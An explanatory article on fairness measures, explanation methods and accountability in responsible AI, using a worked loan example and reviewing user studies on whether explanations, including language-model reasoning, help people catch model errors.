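# Fairness, transparency and accountability in responsible AI: where they conflict and how tools and processes try to meet them together

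## What fairness, transparency and accountability require of an AI system

Responsible AI is the practice of building, buying and running artificial intelligence systems in ways an organisation can defend to the people they affect. Governments and companies have published many sets of principles for it, which overlap heavily. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) summarises a typical set, the Australian Government's, whose eight principles include fairness, transparency and accountability. A fair system does not disadvantage people because of a characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. Transparency means giving people information about a system's purpose, data, performance or limits, or the reasons for its outputs. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must justify the system's conduct to others who can impose consequences.

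Different people make these demands. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, a refused applicant wants to know why, and whether she can get the refusal overturned. The developer wants to find out where the model goes wrong. The loan officer who signs the decision has to judge when to override the model, and may have to answer for that judgment. A regulator wants evidence that the bank obeys the law across thousands of cases.

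The bank cannot work out what to do for any of them from principles alone. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argued that such principles are often too broad to guide practice, and that the field should study the tensions that arise in applying them. Identifying those tensions requires definitions precise enough to apply to a specific case.

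### A loan model and five measures of fairness

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank. They fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic on which law or policy restricts discrimination. The example is invented and assumes we know who would repay, including among the people the bank turns away, which no real lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
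|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 640 | 120 |
| Would default | 160 | 80 |
| Repayers the model approves | 576 | 96 |
| Defaulters the model approves | 64 | 24 |

A group fairness measure is a number that compares how a model treats groups of people. Most such measures compare one of a few rates between groups, all calculated from the counts above.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
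|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 640/800 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 576/640 = 90% | 96/120 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 64/160 = 40% | 24/80 = 30% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 576/640 = 90% | 96/120 = 80% |
| Error rate | (refused repayers + approved defaulters) ÷ all applicants | 128/800 = 16% | 48/200 = 24% |

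Precision and the true positive rate usually differ, but they are equal here only because the model approves the same number of people in each group as would repay.

The simplest fairness criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates, P(approved | A) = P(approved | B). The loan model misses it by 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and the loan example illustrates both. First, a lender can meet parity with careless decisions. If the bank kept its model for A and approved 160 people from B by lottery, both groups would have an approval rate of 80%, but the 160 would include on average 64 defaulters, up from 24 now, and no more repayers. Second, a perfect model, which approves every repayer and no defaulter, would violate parity because it would approve 80% of A and 60%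 of B, the same gap as today.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that a perfect model does satisfy. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. The loan model fails both. To reach equal opportunity without changing its decisions for group A, the bank would have to approve 12 more of group B's repayers, bringing the total to 108 out of 120. If it approved no more defaulters, the false positive rates would stay at 40% and 30%, and the model would still fail equalised odds. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equalised odds implies equal opportunity, but not the reverse.

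*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists other criteria, including equality of accuracy, which the model fails by 8 points, and predictive value parity, which compares both precision and the share of refused people who would default across groups. That share is 60% in group A (96 of 160) and 70% in group B (56 of 80). A refusal is therefore more often a mistake in group A, although B does worse on approval rate, true positive rate, precision and overall error. Someone defending the model could truthfully cite that one figure. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whose complaint counts. The bank cannot avoid that decision by satisfying every measure, because mathematicians have proved that an imperfect model generally cannot do so when groups differ in their repayment rates.

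All these measures use only the decision, the outcome and the group, so an outsider can compute them without opening the model, but for the same reason they cannot show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this by showing that different causal stories, with different intuitions about what is fair, can produce identical statistics. If past discrimination helped to push B's repayment rate down to 60%, the two tables would not show it. The measures also need the sensitive attribute. Deleting it from a bank's data does not guarantee fairness, because a model can often reconstruct it from other features, such as a postcode. Without the attribute, the bank also can no longer check its decisions for gaps between groups.

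Whether a gap has legal consequences depends on the country, and in the US the rules changed in 2026. US credit law had long recognised disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its policy had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a rule removing this "effects test" (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), effective 21 July (GAO, 2026, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact enforcement in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October, civil rights and community groups sued to restore the protections, according to an announcement for one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026,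 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit against the rule. The CFPB's page still lists notices to refused applicants among the regulation's topics, so a US lender may have to explain a refusal to an individual applicant even though the federal regulator no longer treats the pattern of refusals as grounds for liability.

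### Transparency about a system, and explanation of one decision

The bank could be transparent about its model by publishing what the model is for, what data the developers trained it on, how they tested it, and how often it errs in each group. An applicant would still need an explanation of her own case to learn why the bank refused her. Sanderson and colleagues note that designers and developers sometimes use "transparency" and "explainability" as synonyms, which hides this difference.

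One of two ways to explain a single output is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The classic example in lending is a points scorecard. It adds points for each year in a job and subtracts points for each missed payment, and the lender approves applications that score above a threshold. Applicants can redo the sum themselves, and because the scorecard is both the model and the explanation, the explanation cannot misdescribe the model.

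The other route keeps a complex model, perhaps one with millions of parameters, and uses a separate method after training to explain its output. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods are feature attributions, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs, giving more importance to the copies most like the original, and presents the weights in the sum as the explanation.

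SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's chance of repaying at 76% and this applicant's at 50%, below the bank's cut-off of 60%. The model's expected figure is 70% given only her income, 60% given only her missed payments, and 50% given both. If income comes first, it takes off 6 points and the missed payments take off another 20. If the missed payments come first, they take off 16 and income takes off 10. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets −8 and missed payments get −18, which add up to the full 26-point drop. With dozens of features, the number of orders becomes enormous, so the software usually has to approximate.

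A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one payment instead of three. This is easier to act on than a list of each input's share in the output. It can also expose a biased model, for instance when the smallest change is a different postcode.

All post-hoc methods raise the question of fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model does. One common technique is to train a simple surrogate model to imitate the complex one, then explain the surrogate. Sanderson and colleagues observe that this does not affect the original model's accuracy, but the explanation may not reflect the original's processing at all.

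### Accountability as a relation

Fairness measures and explanations concern a model and its outputs, while accountability concerns the people around it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European government, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the AI literature has since adopted this definition.

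Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. A bank that posts its error rates on a website has informed the public, but no particular body has to read them, so Bovens would call this only transparency, a prerequisite for accountability. A bank that consults community groups before launch has let them participate, which is valuable but happens before there is any conduct to judge. A bank that answers questions only when it chooses is not accountable, because it has no obligation to answer. If a bad answer can have no consequences, the bank is only supplying information. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts informal ones such as public disgrace. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still be effective if a parliament acts on them.

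For AI, *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors; courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums; and fines as a consequence. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that people harmed by blameworthy action nearly always belong in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. The refused applicant could then demand an explanation herself instead of hoping that a supervisor takes up her case. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three-part test to AI itself and finds that in too many cases people can neither question nor sanction it. This is a good reason for the actor to be a person or an organisation rather than the AI.

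Accountability has no measure comparable to a true positive rate. Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their catalogue of interactions partly for "not being easily quantifiable". More data would not solve the problem. Two banks could run the same model on the same applicants, and every figure in the tables above would be the same for both, even if one faced a regulator with powers to fine it and the other faced nobody. The parts of accountability also cannot be added up into a score. Bovens objected that broader definitions, which include transparency, responsiveness and liability, combine elements that do not share a scale. On the narrow definition in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use language models, accountability exists only when actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all present, so excellent disclosure cannot make up for a missing forum. Any method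 that ranks models by their scores will therefore leave accountability out unless someone arranges it separately.

### Ten ways the demands interact

Sanderson and colleagues searched the literature and found ten interactions among six aspects of AI principles: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Robustness here means that a system keeps working under changed or hostile conditions.

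| Aspects | Interaction | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Depends on context | Training against manipulated inputs can raise accuracy on small data sets and tends to lower it on large ones |
| Accuracy and fairness | Conflict | Fairness constraints typically lower overall accuracy |
| Accuracy and privacy | Mostly conflict | Privacy noise costs a little accuracy overall and can cost small groups much more |
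| Accuracy and explainability | Depends on context | Developers may choose a simpler, less accurate model, or keep the complex one and explain it afterwards |
| Fairness and robustness | Depends on context | Defences against attack can widen gaps between groups; in text models, resistance to word swaps can narrow them |
| Fairness and privacy | Mostly conflict | Privacy noise hurts under-represented groups most, though special training methods reduce the harm |
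| Fairness and transparency | Mostly support | Disclosure exposes unfairness, but can also help people game the system |
| Privacy and robustness | Support | One training method can serve both |
| Transparency and explainability | Support | Developers can reuse their own understanding of a system in what they disclose |
| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Conflict | Published details help attackers, and help outsiders to re-identify people |

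The conflict in the fairness and privacy row has a simple mechanism. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise so that a result reveals little about any one person's record. If the noise shifts a published count of approvals by 10, the approval rate moves by 1.25 points in group A but by 5 points in group B, which is a quarter of the size. The same protection for each individual therefore distorts the smaller group's rate more.

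The catalogue collects other people's findings and does not measure how large or common the effects are, so some rows are better supported than others. In the boldest, Sanderson and colleagues write that fairness provisions, under all definitions, never improve accuracy, but the four papers they cite, from 2018 to 2021, are thin support for "never". The claim also fits poorly with one of their own definitions, under which the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the most individuals, because fairness in that sense is nearly the same as accuracy. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a constraint cannot make a model more accurate if the model is already as accurate as its data allow. Better data can improve both accuracy and fairness. If a bank learned enough about group B to recognise 12 of the 24 repayers it now refuses, it would both lower its error rate and close the gap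 in true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of equalised odds, which becomes easier to satisfy as a model improves.

The catalogue omits accountability, but *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, gives a simple example of how it can conflict with privacy. Audit logs make it easier to hold someone to account, but they also create privacy risks because they record what people did. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) compare five approaches to settling such cases and conclude that none is likely to suit every organisation.

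### What an explanation is for

Some apparent conflicts arise when people expect one explanation to serve several purposes. A developer needs to diagnose errors. To find out why the model refuses 24 of B's 120 repayers, she needs their files, their true outcomes, their group labels, feature attributions across all the cases and a copy of the model to rerun. She might discover that most of the 24 have short credit histories, which the model counts against them. The bank could not give all this to an applicant because it includes other people's finances, and an applicant would have little use for it.

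In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an applicant needs to be told about an automated credit assessment. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after such an assessment. The scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and the score it disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals behind those values, so that she could verify the result. The Court of Justice, however, reasoned that the right to an explanation exists mainly so that a person can express her view and contest the decision, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough for that. The national court could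 find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also required the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", a standard that a post-hoc account with low fidelity would have trouble meeting.

Newer EU laws also give applicants rights to an explanation. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, as reproduced by Lawplayer, entitles borrowers to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to significant decisions that rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. It requires the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*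 sets out. The consumer federation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues, as the Court did, that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Proof of compliance differs from both. A regulator checking the bank would want the rates by group, the test records and evidence of who approved the model. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to official harmonised standards is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards has appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It also reports that the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Conformity with that kind of standard shows something about how a company works, but not why it refused a particular person.

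So the bank could give every refused applicant a faithful counterfactual explanation and still approve 90% of group A's repayers and 80% of group B's. No single letter would reveal this gap, because seeing it requires comparing the groups. A regulator could see the gap in the table, but could not use the table to tell any of the 24 applicants what to change.

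## Whether explanations help people find a model's errors

The bank's table shows that the model refuses 24 of the 120 people in group B who would repay, but not why. A developer would use explanations to find and fix the cause, while the loan officer needs them to notice when the model is wrong about an individual applicant. Researchers have tested both uses, mostly by planting faults in a model or its explanation and counting how many people catch them.

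### Diagnosing one fault, step by step

Suppose the developer collects the 24 files and computes SHAP values for each. Length of credit history lowers the scores more than any other input. She opens the raw data and sees that many of the 24 applicants came from abroad, and that the bank's software entered their histories as zero months because it found no domestic record. She suspects that the model treats a missing record as a bad one. To test this, she replaces the zeros with each person's real history, runs the model again and counts how many refusals become approvals. If most do, she retrains the model with a separate code for "unknown" and checks the new version on applicants outside the training data.

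The attribution she started from may misdescribe the model. SHAP gives each input one number, which can be a poor summary when inputs act in combination. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests checking for this by training a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the complex model, the developer can generally trust SHAP on that data set. If it is much less accurate, she should be wary. Even a faithful attribution can hide a fault. If the files also list the age of each person's oldest account, which carries almost the same information as length of credit history, SHAP divides the attribution between the two inputs and each looks minor.

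The software shows the developer the words "credit history" and a number, but she herself has to come up with the hypothesis that a zero means a missing record. If it seems natural to her that lenders distrust short histories, she won't look further.

Testing a model by changing its inputs is unreliable when the change creates an applicant who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, because the model's output for that applicant reveals little about how it treats real people. Retraining the model without the suspect input is also an imperfect test, because the model may reconstruct that input from others, as it can with a deleted sensitive attribute.

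The last check can also mislead, because a retrained model can look fixed while making new errors. Suppose it approves 15 of the 24, which raises group B's true positive rate from 80% to 92.5%, and credit history drops down the list of attributions. If it also approves 12 of the 56 defaulters whom the old model refused, B's false positive rate rises from 30% to 45% and precision falls from 80% to 75.5%. Explanations of the 24 files would not reveal this, so the developer has to recompute every rate for both groups.

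### Experiments with planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, examined the first of these steps, whether attributions reveal a fault at all. They placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs. The classifier learned the backgrounds, and could sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy. The link between background and animal is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The attribution methods they tried, including LIME and a version of SHAP, did highlight the background.

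The methods did worse on other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures, the attribution for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a model trained with the right label. When they overwrote a trained network's upper layers with random numbers, several methods still produced nearly the same attributions, so those attributions could not have depended on what the network had learned in those layers.

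They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. Each person saw the images, the model's predictions and attributions from one of three methods. The sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 under the three methods, and the model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the attributions for the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. A loan officer can't check a model's predictions this way, because an application doesn't show whether the person will repay.

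These testers could at least see the fault, because every attribution highlighted the background. A developer often does not know what to look for, and may be looking at cases where the fault does not appear. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one test, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-puberty children in a training set, so that a model for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. To confirm this, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and measured how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as faulty if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no such signal switched it more than 10% of the time. This is the loan developer's input-changing test, and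 it identified the faulty models without using explanations.

On X-rays with the tag, attributions from the faulty model highlighted the tag, but attributions from the sound model often did too, even though that model ignored it. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced only weakly similar pictures for the two models, scoring 0.35 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical. The fault therefore did affect the attributions, but a developer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with. When the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods had difficulty revealing it, even when the researchers tested for the blur directly.

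The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw attributions, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has defined in advance. Among people who had no warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5 (recommending it) with predictions alone and 3 (unsure) with any of the explanations. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2.

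TCAV can test only concepts that someone has already thought of, so it helps more with testing a hypothesis than with forming one. The warning also had a drawback, since the TCAV group's median rating for the sound model was 4 without it and 3 with it. These results cover only images and one set of methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, suggesting in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

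### Data scientists who misread their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists working with tabular data, the kind used in lending. They interviewed six practitioners about common problems, built those problems into a data set of US incomes from 1994, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model trained on it. Six used plots from a GAM and five used SHAP. They asked the data scientists a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer.

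| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age was replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The 1994 data might not suit a present-day model | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

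On average, each person found 2.5 of the six problems. People hardly need a plot to find the last two, because anyone who knows the date of the data can doubt its relevance. For the four faults inside the data, the 11 people made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the questions pointed them to the right inputs. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed that being exactly 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". That person had found the fault but accepted it as a fact about the world. The loan developer would make the same mistake if she found it natural that a history of zero months counts against people.

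Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw doctored plots that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but rated its readiness for deployment about as highly. Across all conditions, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable deployment rating. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and 1.9% could do so for the plots of the whole model.

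GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less taxing. Experience also helped, as people who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings. The experiments are several years old and the software has changed since, but people's errors were mostly in how they reasoned about the plots, and newer versions would not necessarily correct that.

### People who act on a model's output

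The danger for the loan officer is overreliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. An interpretable model might seem the best protection, because she can follow how it reaches its output.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether explanations help people find a model's errors in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

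People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have improved their estimates. The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

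People who studied the coefficients probably failed to notice the odd apartment because they had too much information to take in. But the researchers had used the same formula to design the test case, since they could see from it that extra bathrooms would inflate the price. Transparency therefore helped people analysing the model to find the fault, while making it harder for people using the model to notice. An organisation that publishes its formula should not assume that its staff can then catch the formula's mistakes.

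Explanations can also affect which groups bear the errors. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict occupations from short biographies, with an AI recommendation and an explanation that highlighted words. The explanations did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. When the highlighted words were plainly linked to gender and irrelevant to the job, people overrode more recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, people tended to accept the recommendations, including stereotyped mistakes. A loan officer might similarly object to an explanation that cites a postcode and accept one that cites credit history, even if the credit-history data contain the fault that harms group B.

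Such explanations may fail because they are inaccurate, in which case better methods would solve the problem. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial data and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. A heatmap was meant to mark the part of the graph that decided the AI's answer. Each participant saw heatmaps with a single level of accuracy, overlapping the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's answer correctly 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

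Fidelity therefore mattered, and most of the benefit was gone at 70% overlap, though the study could not settle whether the benefit really fell between 100% and 85%. But many people stayed near chance even with perfect heatmaps, so fidelity was not enough. People's ratings of the explanations also tracked their performance only when the heatmaps were perfect, so users of a flawed explanation may be unable to tell that it has confused them. Because the simulated AI made no errors, Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict what it would do, which is easier to study than whether they could catch its errors.

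### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which a loan officer would find easier to read than a heatmap. The explanation's effect on the reader is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each, consisting of an image, a description of a situation, a model's moral verdict and a chain of reasoning. Some chains were sound. In others the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes for 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the inventions and 39.4% of the omissions, but also for 15.5% of the sound chains. Some people who said yes to an omission would have said yes to a sound chain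 too, so 39.4% overstates how well people spotted missing steps. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered chains the researchers examined from six models.

The researchers also varied the tone. With confident wording such as "definitely" or "without doubt", people reported errors in 40.5% of chains, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording, while their trust and their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound chain. In a loan decision, an explanation with an omission might discuss income and missed payments but leave out that the applicant's credit history is unknown. Every sentence would be true, and the loan officer would have to notice that a fact was missing.

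In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on questions readers could not easily check. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

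| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. Their figures don't fully support this. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. Compared with the answer alone, summaries of the traces led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Full traces had the same effect, but it was very small.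 Only the one-sided argument increased the acceptance of wrong answers.

The study is also small. Each condition produced about 200 judgements, so the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% is about 13 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Two-sided arguments had the best results on wrong answers and are worth testing on more people, but the experiment does not show that they work better than a plain reasoning trace.

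The participants' own ratings are better evidence of persuasion. People said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, more than for any other kind of explanation, even though a different model wrote it after the answer was given. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged only 55.8% correctly in the first case, compared with 66.7% in the second. These comparisons were made after the fact, and people may call an explanation helpful because it convinced them. Either way, an organisation that chooses explanations by asking staff which ones they like could pick those that most weaken staff scrutiny.

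Explanations can conflict with accountability if they persuade a loan officer to agree with the model whether or not it is right. The bank can still point to her as the human check who answers for the decision, and she may have to justify it to a regulator, but her justification will repeat the software's explanation, and nobody will have examined the case independently. Records of how often she overrides the model would not reveal the problem. The model is right for 84% of applicants in group A and 76% in group B, so even a careful officer would agree with it most of the time. The errors that a careless officer lets through would fall more heavily on group B.

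### Designs that helped people catch errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a simple remedy for the overload in their apartment study. In their fourth experiment, they showed randomly chosen participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message corrected the model's price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had made them up. A bank would need a second model to flag unusual applications, and that model would miss the first model's errors on applicants who look ordinary.

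In their third experiment, everyone estimated all the prices before learning that there was a model, and the people who later saw its formula corrected its prices for the odd apartments as well as the people who didn't see it. This suggests asking the loan officer to record her own view before she sees the model's prediction. The evidence for this is weaker than for the alert, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or see the model first. They also suggested hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, but did not test this.

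Telling the checker what kind of error to look for can help a great deal, at least when the checker is an AI model. Park and colleagues asked models to find faults in the same reasoning chains using different prompts. When asked a general question, the models caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt listed the types of error, they caught 79%, and the false alarm rate on sound chains stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The researchers did not test these prompts on people.

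Those false alarms reflect a wider problem, since many measures make people more suspicious of a model without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which interventions reduced overreliance on language-model advice but did not help people rely on it when they should. They also cite a more encouraging experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which showing sources, or inconsistencies in the model's explanation, reduced reliance on wrong answers. A bank that tests a new screen for its officers therefore has to count both the wrong outputs they catch and the right ones they reject.

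The bank could do this by mixing old applications with known outcomes into an officer's work and seeing how she handles the ones the model got wrong. This would work for loans that the bank granted and the borrower failed to repay, but not for the 24 people in group B whom the model wrongly refuses, because the bank doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

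## How simpler models and approximate explanations can be less fair

The bank could avoid the problem of fidelity by replacing its model with an interpretable one, such as a short decision tree. Staff could then read the model, and outsiders could check it for bias more easily. But developers usually make a model readable by having it ignore some of the differences between applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, ignoring such differences reduces both fairness and accuracy.

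### Simplification as averaging

Their mathematical model covers any decision with a limited number of places, such as hiring, lending or college admission. Each applicant has a set of features and belongs either to an advantaged group A or to a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives the true quality of every combination of features. It ignores group membership, so two applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they come from. Group D's disadvantage lies in how often its members have the better combinations. If f(x) > f(x′), then

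μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D),

where μ is the share of all applicants with those features in that group. In words, the higher the quality, the more A-applicants there are for each D-applicant.

A selection rule sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average quality. It then admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards, using a lottery when a cell has more people than there are places left. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if it averages people of different quality and each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. Dropping a feature produces such cells, and so does a decision tree, where each branch ends in a cell. They judge a rule by its efficiency, the average true quality of the people it admits, and its equity, the share of those people who come from group D.

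Suppose 120 applicants to a college all have strong grades. Group A has 80 people with strong essays and 20 with weak ones, and group D has 10 of each. An applicant with a strong essay has a true quality of 1.0 and one with a weak essay 0.6. To simplify its rule, the college stops reading essays, so all 120 fall into one cell with an average quality of 0.9. The table compares this rule with four others when there are 60 places.

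| Rule | Average quality | D's share of places | Strong essays admitted, A | Strong essays admitted, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays, lottery among all 120 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignore essays, take group A first | 0.92 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Take D's ten strong essays first, then a lottery | 0.91 | 24.2% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Rank by essay, lottery for ties | 1.00 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
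| Rank by essay, D first in ties | 1.00 | 16.7% | 62.5% | 100% |

### Every simple rule has a better alternative

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem is that every simple rule is "strictly improvable", meaning that some other rule is at least as good on both efficiency and equity for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number. In the example, taking D's ten strong essays first raises average quality from 0.90 to about 0.91 and D's share from 16.7% to 24.2%.

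The proof generalises this move. If a cell contains both groups and people of different quality, the new rule moves some of the best D-applicants out of it and places them higher. Efficiency rises because these applicants are better than the cell's average, and equity rises because they all come from D. In some cells the rule must instead move the weakest A-applicants down.

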